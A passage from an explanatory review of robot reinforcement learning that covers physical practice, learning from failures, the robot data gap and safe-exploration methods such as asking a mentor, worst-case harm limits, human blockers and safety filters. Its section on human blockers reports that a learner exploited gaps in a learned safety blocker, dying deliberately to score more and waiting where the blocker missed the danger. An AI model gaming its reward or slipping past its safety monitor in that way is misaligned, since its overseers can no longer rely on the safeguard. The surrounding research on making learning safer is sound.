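Another experiment targeted a single mistake. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 rollouts with corrections for the same experiment. The result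 is therefore good evidence that RECAP can remove a known fault, but it is unclear whether practice alone removed this one.

The researchers also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, according to the paper, but the company's web page describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. Neither account gives the number of failed drinks. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it, and a third assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory.

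These runs show useful endurance, but they are weaker evidence of robustness in the sense used here. In the measured tests, each robot practised and was tested in the same setting, so the figures measure reliability under familiar conditions. The laundry run in a new home is the main sign that the skill carries over. The experiments also don't compare physical practice with simulated practice. Physical practice may well be the better choice for these tasks for now, since cloth and liquids are hard to simulate.

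### Starting in simulation and continuing on hardware

RECAP uses demonstrations to give the robot a reasonable starting point. Training in simulation can do this too, and a robot that already knows roughly what to do wastes less time on hopeless or dangerous movements. But continuing the same training on hardware can destroy what the robot learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens, using more than 100 physical training runs on an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows steering commands, and a fast remote-controlled car that has to park.

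Each robot had a policy and a critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, much like QT-Opt's Q-function. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. The critic learned its estimates from simulated physics, so they become wrong on hardware. If the critic overestimates the return from a bad action, the policy starts to use that action, which takes the robot into situations where the critic's estimates are even less accurate. The policy then gets worse again. The researchers call this a "downward spiral".

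Their analysis suggests letting the critic catch up before changing the policy. In simplified form,

damage to the policy update ≤ β · c · qᴹ · e

where e is the critic's error, q is the share of that error left after one critic update, M is the number of critic updates for each policy update, β is the size of the policy's learning step, and c measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. If q is 0.9, then 90% of the error remains after one critic update, but only 12% remains after 20.

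The experiments support this. A common default is to update the policy after every critic update and to use the same learning rate for both. With these settings, training was unstable and did not improve the policy on any of the three robots. With one policy update for every 20 critic updates and a lower learning rate for the policy, the policy improved on all three.

Another harmful default is to discard all earlier data and learn only from new attempts. The researchers got better results by drawing half of the training examples from older data at first and gradually reducing that share to zero. Data from a few previous physical runs made learning clearly faster on all the robots, and in further experiments simulator data made it more stable. When no older data are available, the robot can first run its simulation-trained policy for 5 to 20 episodes without learning. Skipping this step noticeably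 worsened results for the walking robot and the car but not for the arm.

The simulated training also mattered. The researchers trained one version of the walking policy in 128 randomized simulations at once and another in 8,192. Both versions did equally well in simulation, but on the physical robot the first was less stable and earned much less reward.

With these choices, the arm needed about ten minutes of training on hardware, including resets. Before this training, it could find and reach for the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it; afterwards, it succeeded almost every time. The car, which had often overshot its parking place, parked faster and more precisely. The walking robot's improvement is harder to interpret, because the researchers had deliberately limited the commands it practised in simulation to leave something for it to learn on hardware.

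Ten minutes of physical practice is far less than the months that Google's arms needed, but lifting one cube is also a much narrower task. The study supports a limited role for physical experience, in which a robot learns most of a skill in simulation and corrects the remaining errors on hardware. Physical practice also made some policies worse, so real failures don't automatically make a robot more reliable. People still had to reset the robots and monitor their safety.

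### The cost of experience and the data gap

Physical practice is practical for a single task. If every attempt at a box took the full ten minutes, one RECAP round of 960 attempts would take 160 robot-hours, or a little over two days with three robots working around the clock. People also have to reset the scenes, judge the results and give corrections. Each round also takes an average of 200 hours of computing on a high-end Nvidia H100 chip. Doing this for every task a general-purpose robot might need to perform is harder.

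Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimates the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of recordings from operators steering robots holds about one year of data and took many people and robots almost a year to collect. At that rate, matching the vision-language model's training data would take 100,000 years. The Robot Report presents the estimate as a challenge to technology leaders such as Elon Musk, who expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons and butlers within a few years.

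The figure is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast, because data collection can speed up. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, they would gather 100,000 years of data in ten years. No one knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, either. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sergey Levine estimated that the datasets used to train models on images, text and other inputs were 10 to 100 times larger than his company's. That gap is far smaller than Goldberg's, which shows how much the estimate depends on the unit of measurement. Counting only hours can also make the gap look too small, because thousands of robots repeating one movement would add many hours of data but little variety.

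Levine considers the total less important than the amount needed to get started. Once a robot is useful enough for people to want it, he argues, its work produces new data, which improve the robot and let people give it more to do. He calls this a flywheel. He did not address Goldberg's estimate directly, but the two largely agree that working robots should collect the data. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out when that happens.

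Goldberg and Levine disagree mainly about how to build the first useful robots. Goldberg would combine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, because it can make a robot reliable enough to sell before the data exist. Levine relies more on large general models, whose existing knowledge should let them learn quickly from practice. Ambi's record supports Goldberg for narrow tasks, but parcel sorting provides little evidence about whether such data will help a robot in a kitchen.

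Patel objected that companies had already deployed language models to huge numbers of people without starting an obvious flywheel. Levine answered that one arguably exists, because developers study how their models behave and adjust them. He thinks robots may have an easier time, since anyone can see that a T-shirt is badly folded, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. A flywheel for robots is still mostly a plan. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine writes that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations.

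The plan also depends on mistakes doing little harm. Levine says a family might let a child wash the dishes unsupervised and accept a broken plate, but would never let a teenager learn to drive alone. Even in the kitchen, he doesn't expect a robot to make every mistake itself. A model that has learned from text and images can already work out what might happen to someone who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor.

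## What failures add to successes

Most of the robots described so far failed often while they learned, but that doesn't show that the failures taught them anything. If a robot succeeds in 700 of 1,000 attempts, the 700 successes might account for all of its improvement. To test whether failures help, researchers have to compare training that uses them with training that doesn't.

Developers use a failed attempt in four ways:

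- as an example of what to avoid, by making the failed actions less likely
- as a marker of where the policy needs practice
- as a starting point for recovery, by continuing from the scene the failure left behind
- as a measurement of reliability, by counting how often the policy fails

### How successes alone can hide a risk

Suppose a robot can pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim. The handle grip takes 60 steps and works 95% of the time, while the rim grip takes 40 steps and works 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average return is 0.95 for the handle grip and 0.60 for the rim grip. If the developers keep only successful attempts, every return in the data is 1, so a value function trained on them gives both grips a value of 1 and cannot rank the rim grip lower.

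A reward that also penalizes time, like RECAP's, makes this worse. Suppose each step costs 1, a failure costs 1,000, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The average returns are then

handle: −60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −110

rim: −40 − 0.40 × 1,000 = −440

Without the failures, the values are −60 and −40, so the value function rates the rim higher. Collecting more successes wouldn't correct this, because the data would still omit the number of failed attempts.

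A policy can still learn from successes alone if they come from its own attempts. If it tries each grip 100 times, it collects 95 successes with the handle and 60 with the rim. If it then imitates all 155 successes, it will choose the handle 95/155 = 61% of the time, up from 50%. The policy improves this way only if some attempts fail, though the failures don't need to be stored.

Storing the failures helps only if training treats them differently from successes. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) describes adding 8,000 failed attempts to the training data for a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. An imitation policy copied the failed movements, and its success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. A policy that practised inside a world model improved from 20.5% to 22.5% when the world model learned from the same failures. Both changes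 are small. *Failing Forward* (2026) proposes training one part of the robot model only on successful actions and another only on failed ones.

It also helps to record what went wrong. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts, about 69% of them failures, and defined 36 types of error, such as missing or losing a grasp. They trained a model to recognize these errors and used it in reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks. The starting policy succeeded 38.0% of the time. Practice with a reward for success alone raised this to 40.8%, and also rewarding estimated progress gave 40.0%. Adding a penalty for recognized errors to that combined reward raised success to 50.6%. The policies failed during practice in all three cases, so the gain came from more detailed feedback about the failures.

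### A fleet that matches its failures to its successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of failure as a marker. In its approach, called Collective Experience Learning, up to 96 two-armed robots run the same policy, pool their recordings and receive the updated policy. The training method, FERT, uses failures to decide which successes to study, and the policy never imitates a failed action.

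When an attempt fails, FERT takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending about a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It compares the camera images and joint positions with those in the stored successes, allowing for a successful robot that took up to twice as long over the same movement. It then selects the ten closest matches, extends each by a second in both directions, and gives the actions in them a higher priority:

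new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the action sequence inside the match

During training, the policy imitates action sequences drawn in proportion to their priority. A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies inside a match for each of the next ten failures, its priority rises to about 6.2, while the priority of a sequence that lies inside none of the matches falls to about 0.14. The policy therefore practises the first sequence about 44 times as often as the second. For example, if robots keep failing to place the lid on a box, the policy trains more on recordings in which the lid went on properly.

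Yu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this should help. If a task consists of independent stages, and stage k fails with probability φₖ, the benefit of one more successful example from that stage is proportional to φₖ². One factor of φₖ appears because training on another success barely changes a policy that almost always succeeds at that stage. The other appears because improving such a stage adds little to the whole task's success rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is therefore worth 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time.

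The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows results for the largest fleet used on each task.

| Success on the two test robots | Robots in training | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two flowers and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
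| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Screw parts of a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

The comparison with RECAP favours FERT in several ways. RECAP started from the same policies and also received human corrections, but the researchers trained it for only one round, whereas its developers used several rounds for some tasks. For phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new recordings, while FERT's 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. The researchers also replaced RECAP's value function, which had learned from many tasks, with a smaller one for each task. The results therefore don't show which method makes better use of the same data.

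### How much of the gain came from the failures

To isolate the effect of the failures, Yu and colleagues trained 16 robots on phone packaging with and without the matching step. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the step but fell to 64.2% without it, when the policy drew evenly on all the stored successes. In this test, failure guidance therefore accounted for the whole gain of 7.5 percentage points and prevented a loss of 15 points.

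The policy should have improved by imitating its own successes, as it did in the mug example. One possible reason for the decline is that easy situations produce more successes and so dominate the data. During the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while others mostly failed.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain, partly because training was also sensitive to other settings. Lowering the factor of 0.88 to 0.8 reduced success to 70.8%, and leaving out the extra second on each side of a match reduced it to 57.5%. The researchers had chosen these settings for the full method, and a version without failure guidance might have done better with its own settings. They also didn't repeat the comparison with 96 robots, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 98.3% came from failure guidance and how much from the additional data. With only eight robots, FERT lowered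 the policy's success rate to 70.8%.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation. They identified the kinds of movement in which a policy often failed, then gave it extra training on successful demonstrations of those movements. Average success over five tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% after the same amount of training on randomly chosen demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations based on failures worked better than choosing them at random on four tasks and worse on the fifth. Simulated failures can therefore show where a policy needs practice, at least when it is tested in the same simulator.

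The fleet also relied heavily on people. Policies trained to imitate human demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Training on corrections from people who took over during attempts raised this to 81.0%, and FERT then raised it to 97.3%. For phone packaging, the corrections accounted for most of the improvement, raising success from 1.7% to 79.2%. FERT needed no further demonstrations or corrections, but operators still had to judge every attempt, reset the scene and watch for danger. At full speed, the 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute.

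### Practising what goes wrong

A robot can also use its failures to choose its next task. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, built a system called FIND for a robot arm with eight tasks, including hanging a mug on a rack and taking it off again. A model that interprets images, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and determines which tasks are possible. FIND then picks one of these at random, giving each task the weight

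weight = 1 − success rate over the last 20 attempts

with a small minimum so that no task disappears. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 30% of the time, it practises them with probabilities of about 8%, 38% and 54%.

After each attempt, the same model compares photographs from before and after to determine whether the robot succeeded. This result is the reward used to train a small network that adjusts the movements produced by a fixed vision-language-action model. Across five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. Improvement was much slower when training did not favour tasks the robot was weak at.

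FIND reduces the need for resets by starting each attempt from the scene the last one left. The robot can try to take a mug off the rack if it is there, or hang it if it is on the table. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to rearrange the scene only 30 times, 21 of them because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. This works because the eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, and because the robot could already do each task some of the time.

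Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, narrow the practice further with a method called PARTS, which trains only the steps of a long task that keep failing. This saves time because those steps have the most room for improvement. If four steps each succeed 98% of the time and a fifth succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.98⁴ × 0.5 = 46% of the time. Perfecting the four good steps would raise this only to 50%, but improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 83%.

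In PARTS, people watch the robot fail and identify the weak steps, sometimes tracing a failure to an earlier movement. For example, a robot may fail to insert an earbud because it is holding the charging case at a bad angle. Small networks then learn to correct the robot's movements during those steps, with a separate reward for each step. The method also retrains these networks on all the successes and a random sample of the failures, which serve as examples of what to avoid.

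When a robot had to move a cable from one router to another, 29 minutes of practice at plugging it in raised success on the whole task from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts. Robots that practised for the same time using three other methods, without this step-by-step approach, succeeded 4, 13 and 14 times. These robots also failed during training, so the comparison shows the value of knowing where failures occur rather than of having more of them. With the step-by-step approach, the success rate for inserting two earbuds quadrupled but stayed below 50%.

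### Starting from a failure, real or staged

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between failures and additional successes on a physical robot. They trained a policy to stack blocks and put a block in a basket, then let it fail. Operators took over from the failed scenes, such as a dropped block, and completed the task. The researchers trained one new policy with these recoveries and another with the same amount of ordinary successful demonstrations. The policy trained with recoveries succeeded 7 percentage points more often on average, over 50 attempts at each task. It did better on both tasks, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few attempts.

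The experiment doesn't show that the robot had to cause the failures itself. An operator could have put a block where a robot might drop it, just as Ge and colleagues staged failed scenes for people to repair. Staging is cheap and safe, but developers have to guess which failures will occur instead of observing them in the policy's own attempts.

MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations included planned retries after a missed or dropped object. Deshpande and colleagues report no comparison with a version trained without these retries, so the retries' contribution is unknown.

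Xu and colleagues' results with altered demonstrations suggest that staged failures can replace a policy's own failures for world models, though their test favoured the altered demonstrations. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses both kinds of failure. Disturbing the simulator produces a wide range of crude mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. Earlier versions of the policy supply subtler mistakes, such as letting go slightly too soon, which can look almost the same as a success.

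### Near misses and other robots' failures

A near miss, such as a grip that slips and then holds, can replace a failure for some purposes. Of the 8,988 successful attempts that Zhao and colleagues annotated in detail, 379 contained an error. If the reward measures only final success, these attempts earn the same reward as error-free ones. If it also subtracts 1 for each step, a slip that adds 30 steps lowers the return by 30, so the value function can learn to assign lower value to slipping.

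But near misses don't show how often a slip ends in a drop. Suppose half of all slips do, and the penalty is 30 for a near miss and 1,000 for a drop. The average penalty for a slip is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 515, but a value function trained only on the near misses would estimate it at 30. The probability that a slip ends in a drop has to come from real drops, a simulator or records of other robots.

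Yu and colleagues' study suggests that a robot can learn well from other robots' failures. FERT could match a failure on one robot to a success on another, and the two test robots benefited from the training even though they had contributed no data to it. Relying on one robot's experience could even be harmful. In the earlier stage of training, human corrections collected on a single robot reduced the test robots' success rate at assembling the stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, while corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The larger fleet also supplied more data, which may explain part of the difference.

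All these robots were the same model and ran versions of the same policy, so they probably shared many weaknesses. Failures are harder to share between different systems. A fixed arm can learn little from a humanoid's fall, and one policy's failures may not show where another needs practice. These failures can still help train world models or suggest situations to test.

Few such records exist so far. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, found that developers often discard failed and nearly failed attempts or label them only roughly. It recommends recording when a failure began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face that intends to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots of several kinds and to release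 every attempt, including the failures. O'Shei expects the records to help robots learn to recover, but nobody has yet tested this by training a policy on them.

### Counting failures

Developers also need failures to measure reliability, even if the policy never learns from them. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticized robotics papers for describing policy failures in too little detail and usually leaving out statistical analysis. Such analysis shows how uncertain a measured failure rate is. In the fleet study, the phone-packaging policy failed twice in 120 attempts, a rate of 1.7%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 6%. For a robot packing 1,000 phones, that range corresponds to about 5 to 60 failures.

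A robot's reliability depends on the particular machine and the place where it works, so failures in a simulator or on another robot can't fully replace measuring it there. The number of attempts needed grows as failures become rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

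## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the robots described so far could fail hundreds of times because a person put the objects back afterwards. Other failures, such as an injury or a destroyed robot, can't be undone. A learning system sometimes has to try actions whose results it can't predict in order to get new information, and one of those actions may cause an irreversible failure. Researchers call the problem of learning without such harm "safe exploration."

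In an interview with the AI company Imbue, Sergey Levine, who favours training on physical robots, said that a home robot left to practise with an ordinary reinforcement learning program would probably wave its arm around and break the window, then the dishes and then itself.

Some prior knowledge can prevent many irreversible mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Knowing even a little about tigers is enough to tell that the book is safer. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in where such knowledge comes from and how much harm follows if it is wrong.

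### What trial and error takes for granted

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which here means the total reward it loses over T steps compared with a good policy. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If a learner makes √T mistakes, it makes 1,000 in a million steps. That error rate of 0.1% is excellent if each mistake is a dropped mug. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of killing someone, the chance that nobody dies is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

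The proofs behind such guarantees usually assume that the learner can reach any state from any other, or that someone resets it from time to time. The learner can then try everything, because good performance later makes up for early mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that some theorists make the same assumption less obviously, by comparing a learner only with the best policy from its current position. A learner that has fallen into a trap then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there.

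Without an assumption of this kind, a learner with no prior knowledge or help cannot be guaranteed high reward. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which.

The chance of survival falls with each such choice. Suppose a robot meets one new situation after another, each with ten possible actions, one of them ruinous. If it chooses at random, it survives one situation with probability 0.9 and 20 situations with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. A robot that survives all 20 has no disasters in its record, but it still faces a 10% risk in the next situation if that situation is unlike the earlier ones. If someone identifies the ruinous action in 18 of the 20 situations beforehand, the robot has to guess only twice and survives with probability 0.9^2, or 81%.

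### An agent that has to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about traps. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer program could generate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. If the real environment never reaches a point where nearly the maximum reward is available forever, then with probability 1, any event will either happen or move permanently out of such an agent's reach.

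If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof works because the agent can't rule anything out. Suppose it has tried some behaviour 50 times with poor results. Its experience still fits a world in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world can't ignore that world, so it tries again, and the same argument applies to the 52nd attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

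The theorem rules out a learner that relies on its own trials, is certain to find the best behaviour in any world and also stays safe. No practical robot has to meet such a demanding standard, so the theorem doesn't imply that learning robots will destroy themselves. An agent that weighs probabilities may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

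Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Mentee is an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, and it is only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

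### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often a learner would have to ask for help. At each step, the learner meets a situation s and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in s. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. They want the learner's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as T grows, while the learner asks on a shrinking share of steps.

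The researchers prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question falls to zero, the worst-case extra probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, chosen so that knowing the safe action in one group gives no information about the safe action in the next. A learner that rarely asks has to guess in most groups.

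The result becomes positive when advice carries over between similar situations. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, the researchers assume that

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Suppose L is 0.1 per centimetre and the mentor has shown a robot how to lift a pan of hot oil. If the pan now stands 0.1 centimetres from its earlier position, repeating the mentor's action adds at most 0.01 to the risk. The learner must also know a set of policies that contains the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm then follows its learned policy in familiar situations and asks when the nearest relevant advice is too far away. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it satisfies

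extra chance of catastrophe ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation.

The 2025 paper extends this to tasks in which actions change later situations, nobody resets the learner, and the learner has to earn reward as well as stay safe. Regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing by T gives an upper limit on the share of steps on which the learner asks a question. If the ignored factors are about 1, the learner asks on at most about 3% of the first million steps when one number describes each situation, 53% when ten do, and 93% when a hundred do.

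Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak when n is large, and suggest that existing recordings could reduce the learner's need to ask questions. They also assume that the learner can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no current method can do. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a learner can approach a mentor's performance using only the mentor's answers, without a reward signal and without having to experience a catastrophe. As in DAgger, the learner asks the mentor about situations that its own actions have produced, so its behaviour still determines what it learns. The researchers would like to model how a learner without a mentor could become more careful after a lesser mistake, as people do after food poisoning. This would be another use for the near misses discussed earlier.

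### Why a limit on average harm permits disasters

Engineers often write a safety requirement as a constrained decision process, which keeps harm separate from reward:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total harm, and d is the limit. Keeping harm separate from reward stops a policy from trading extra harm for extra reward once it reaches the limit. But the limit applies to the average over many episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and harm of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average harm is 10, well within a limit of 25, even though the harm in those ten episodes is four times the limit.

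A limit on average harm works well for damage that people can repair or pay for, such as wear on a gearbox, but poorly for injuries. If the developers assign an injury a harm of 1,000, a policy that injures someone once in 50 episodes has an average harm of 20 per episode and stays within the limit. Setting the limit d to zero would prevent this in theory, but almost any movement near people carries some risk, so perhaps only a robot that stays still would meet it.

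Tetteh and Fleming propose applying the limit to the average harm in the worst tenth of episodes. They tested five standard methods on simulated navigation among hazards, with a limit of 25. On the one task where they tested all five, three methods earned high rewards, but their harm averaged 47 to 52 across all episodes, which was already over the limit. A fourth method met the limit with an average of 19, but it earned little reward and its worst tenth averaged 139. Over three navigation tasks, average harm in the worst tenth ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

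Penalizing harm more strongly did not help on the main navigation task. Reward fell almost to zero, and average harm in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods brought that average within the harm limit without losing much reward. The researchers suggest this is because the runners could often succeed safely, while the navigating robots rarely could. A stricter limit therefore can't make a policy both safe and useful if the policy has no reliable way to do the task safely. Even a policy that meets the stricter limit can cause an occasional disaster, because the limit applies to the average of the worst tenth and not to each episode.

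### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The most direct protection is to have a person stop a bad action before the machine carries it out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* on three Atari games, where they defined certain events as catastrophic, such as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, while the learner received a penalty for trying it. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

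In Pong and Space Invaders, learners protected this way caused no catastrophes and still played well, while unprotected learners caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote, the Blocker reduced deaths on the first level from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed after 16 million frames because learners can exploit gaps in a protection, as they can exploit errors in a simulator. The learner had learned that it could score more by dying and repeating the level, and that the Blocker didn't recognize the danger when the learner waited for the coyote in the top right corner.

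The experiment also tested whether a learner stops causing catastrophes once it has experienced enough of them. In a comparison version, the learner received large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked them. It caused far fewer than an unprotected learner but never stopped completely. In Pong, further training kept overwriting what it had learned about the danger, so it had to cause new catastrophes to learn it again.

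Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The person saw a catastrophic attempt once in 166 observations because the learner was still careless. A learner that had already become careful would make such an attempt about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which new dangers appear only after long exploration, they estimate at least a year. Their method also works only when a last-moment action can prevent the catastrophe and the person can react in time.

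Newer systems apply related ideas to physical robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods such as HIL-SERL generally rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. The paper gives these jobs to a second learned agent and keeps the human as a backup. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a robot hand's world model to also predict whether a person is about to intervene, and the policy learns to avoid actions that would make this likely. The prediction isn't part of the reward because it describes an operator's habits rather than task success. Both approaches could reduce human labour, but a learned supervisor can miss dangers that its training did not cover, as the Blocker did.

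Human supervisors also stop paying attention. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examine two fatal road crashes in which a human driver could have overridden the automation but did not do so in time. They conclude that the companies had formal safeguards but had not made sure people were ready to use them. Labour cost estimates like the one above assume that the supervisor stays alert throughout.

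### Safety filters and cautious policies

A safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a rule. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. Safety filters work well when the designers know the few things that can go wrong, but they can't list every possible failure of a robot on a search-and-rescue mission.

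A filter also needs to predict what the machine will do. A robot moving at speed v that can slow down at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, that distance is 0.25 metres, so a filter could let the robot drive until an obstacle is 0.25 metres away. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 0.5 metres, and a filter that still assumes 0.25 metres acts too late.

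In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle this uncertainty by drawing several models of the robot's behaviour that fit the data so far and requiring each plan to be safe in all of them. If the models include braking rates of 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot has to leave half a metre. As the robot gathers data, the range narrows and it can move more freely. The researchers prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe exploration in simulation and on physical robots. The protection fails if none of the sampled models is close to how the robot behaves on the real floor.

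Some filters restrict the directions in which a robot can move instead of rejecting whole actions. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on one such method, which researchers had already used to fine-tune policies on physical robots playing air hockey. The paper notes that learning becomes harder when the robot has to estimate the safety rule from data, because errors in the estimate can restrict exploration further. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on simple geometric rules for safety, and has the robot replay part of a successful demonstration when it stops making progress. The geometric rules are easy to apply and inspect, but they cover only dangers that someone can describe as shapes and distances.

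A cautious policy trained in simulation can provide another kind of protection. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, which lets a robot explore but returns control to the cautious policy before the robot can use up its allowance of harm. In simplified form, the robot may take its own action only if

harm so far + predicted harm from this action onwards < d

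The robot predicts an action's further harm as if the cautious policy took over straight afterwards, and adds a penalty where its world model is uncertain. If the limit is 10 and the robot has already caused harm of 6, it may take an action with a predicted further harm of 3, but not one with 5. Between physical episodes, the exploring policy practises in the world model, where it can try dangerous actions freely. Practice episodes end when the cautious policy would take over, which rewards the robot for finding better behaviour that doesn't trigger a takeover.

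Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot respects the limit in every training episode, and report that tests on hardware support the theory. The proof assumes that the robot's motion changes smoothly, that its world model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the cautious policy is safe across the whole range of errors the simulator's physics might contain. A mechanism missing from the simulator, like the soft-close damper in the earlier drawer example, could put the real machine outside that range. The limit is also an average of the kind described above, so a single episode can still go badly even if the robot respects the limit in every episode.

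These methods aim to let a robot improve on hardware without serious failures, which weakens the case for learning from such failures. The robot still needs physical feedback, because it uses its safe attempts to correct its model.

### Physical limits and staged release

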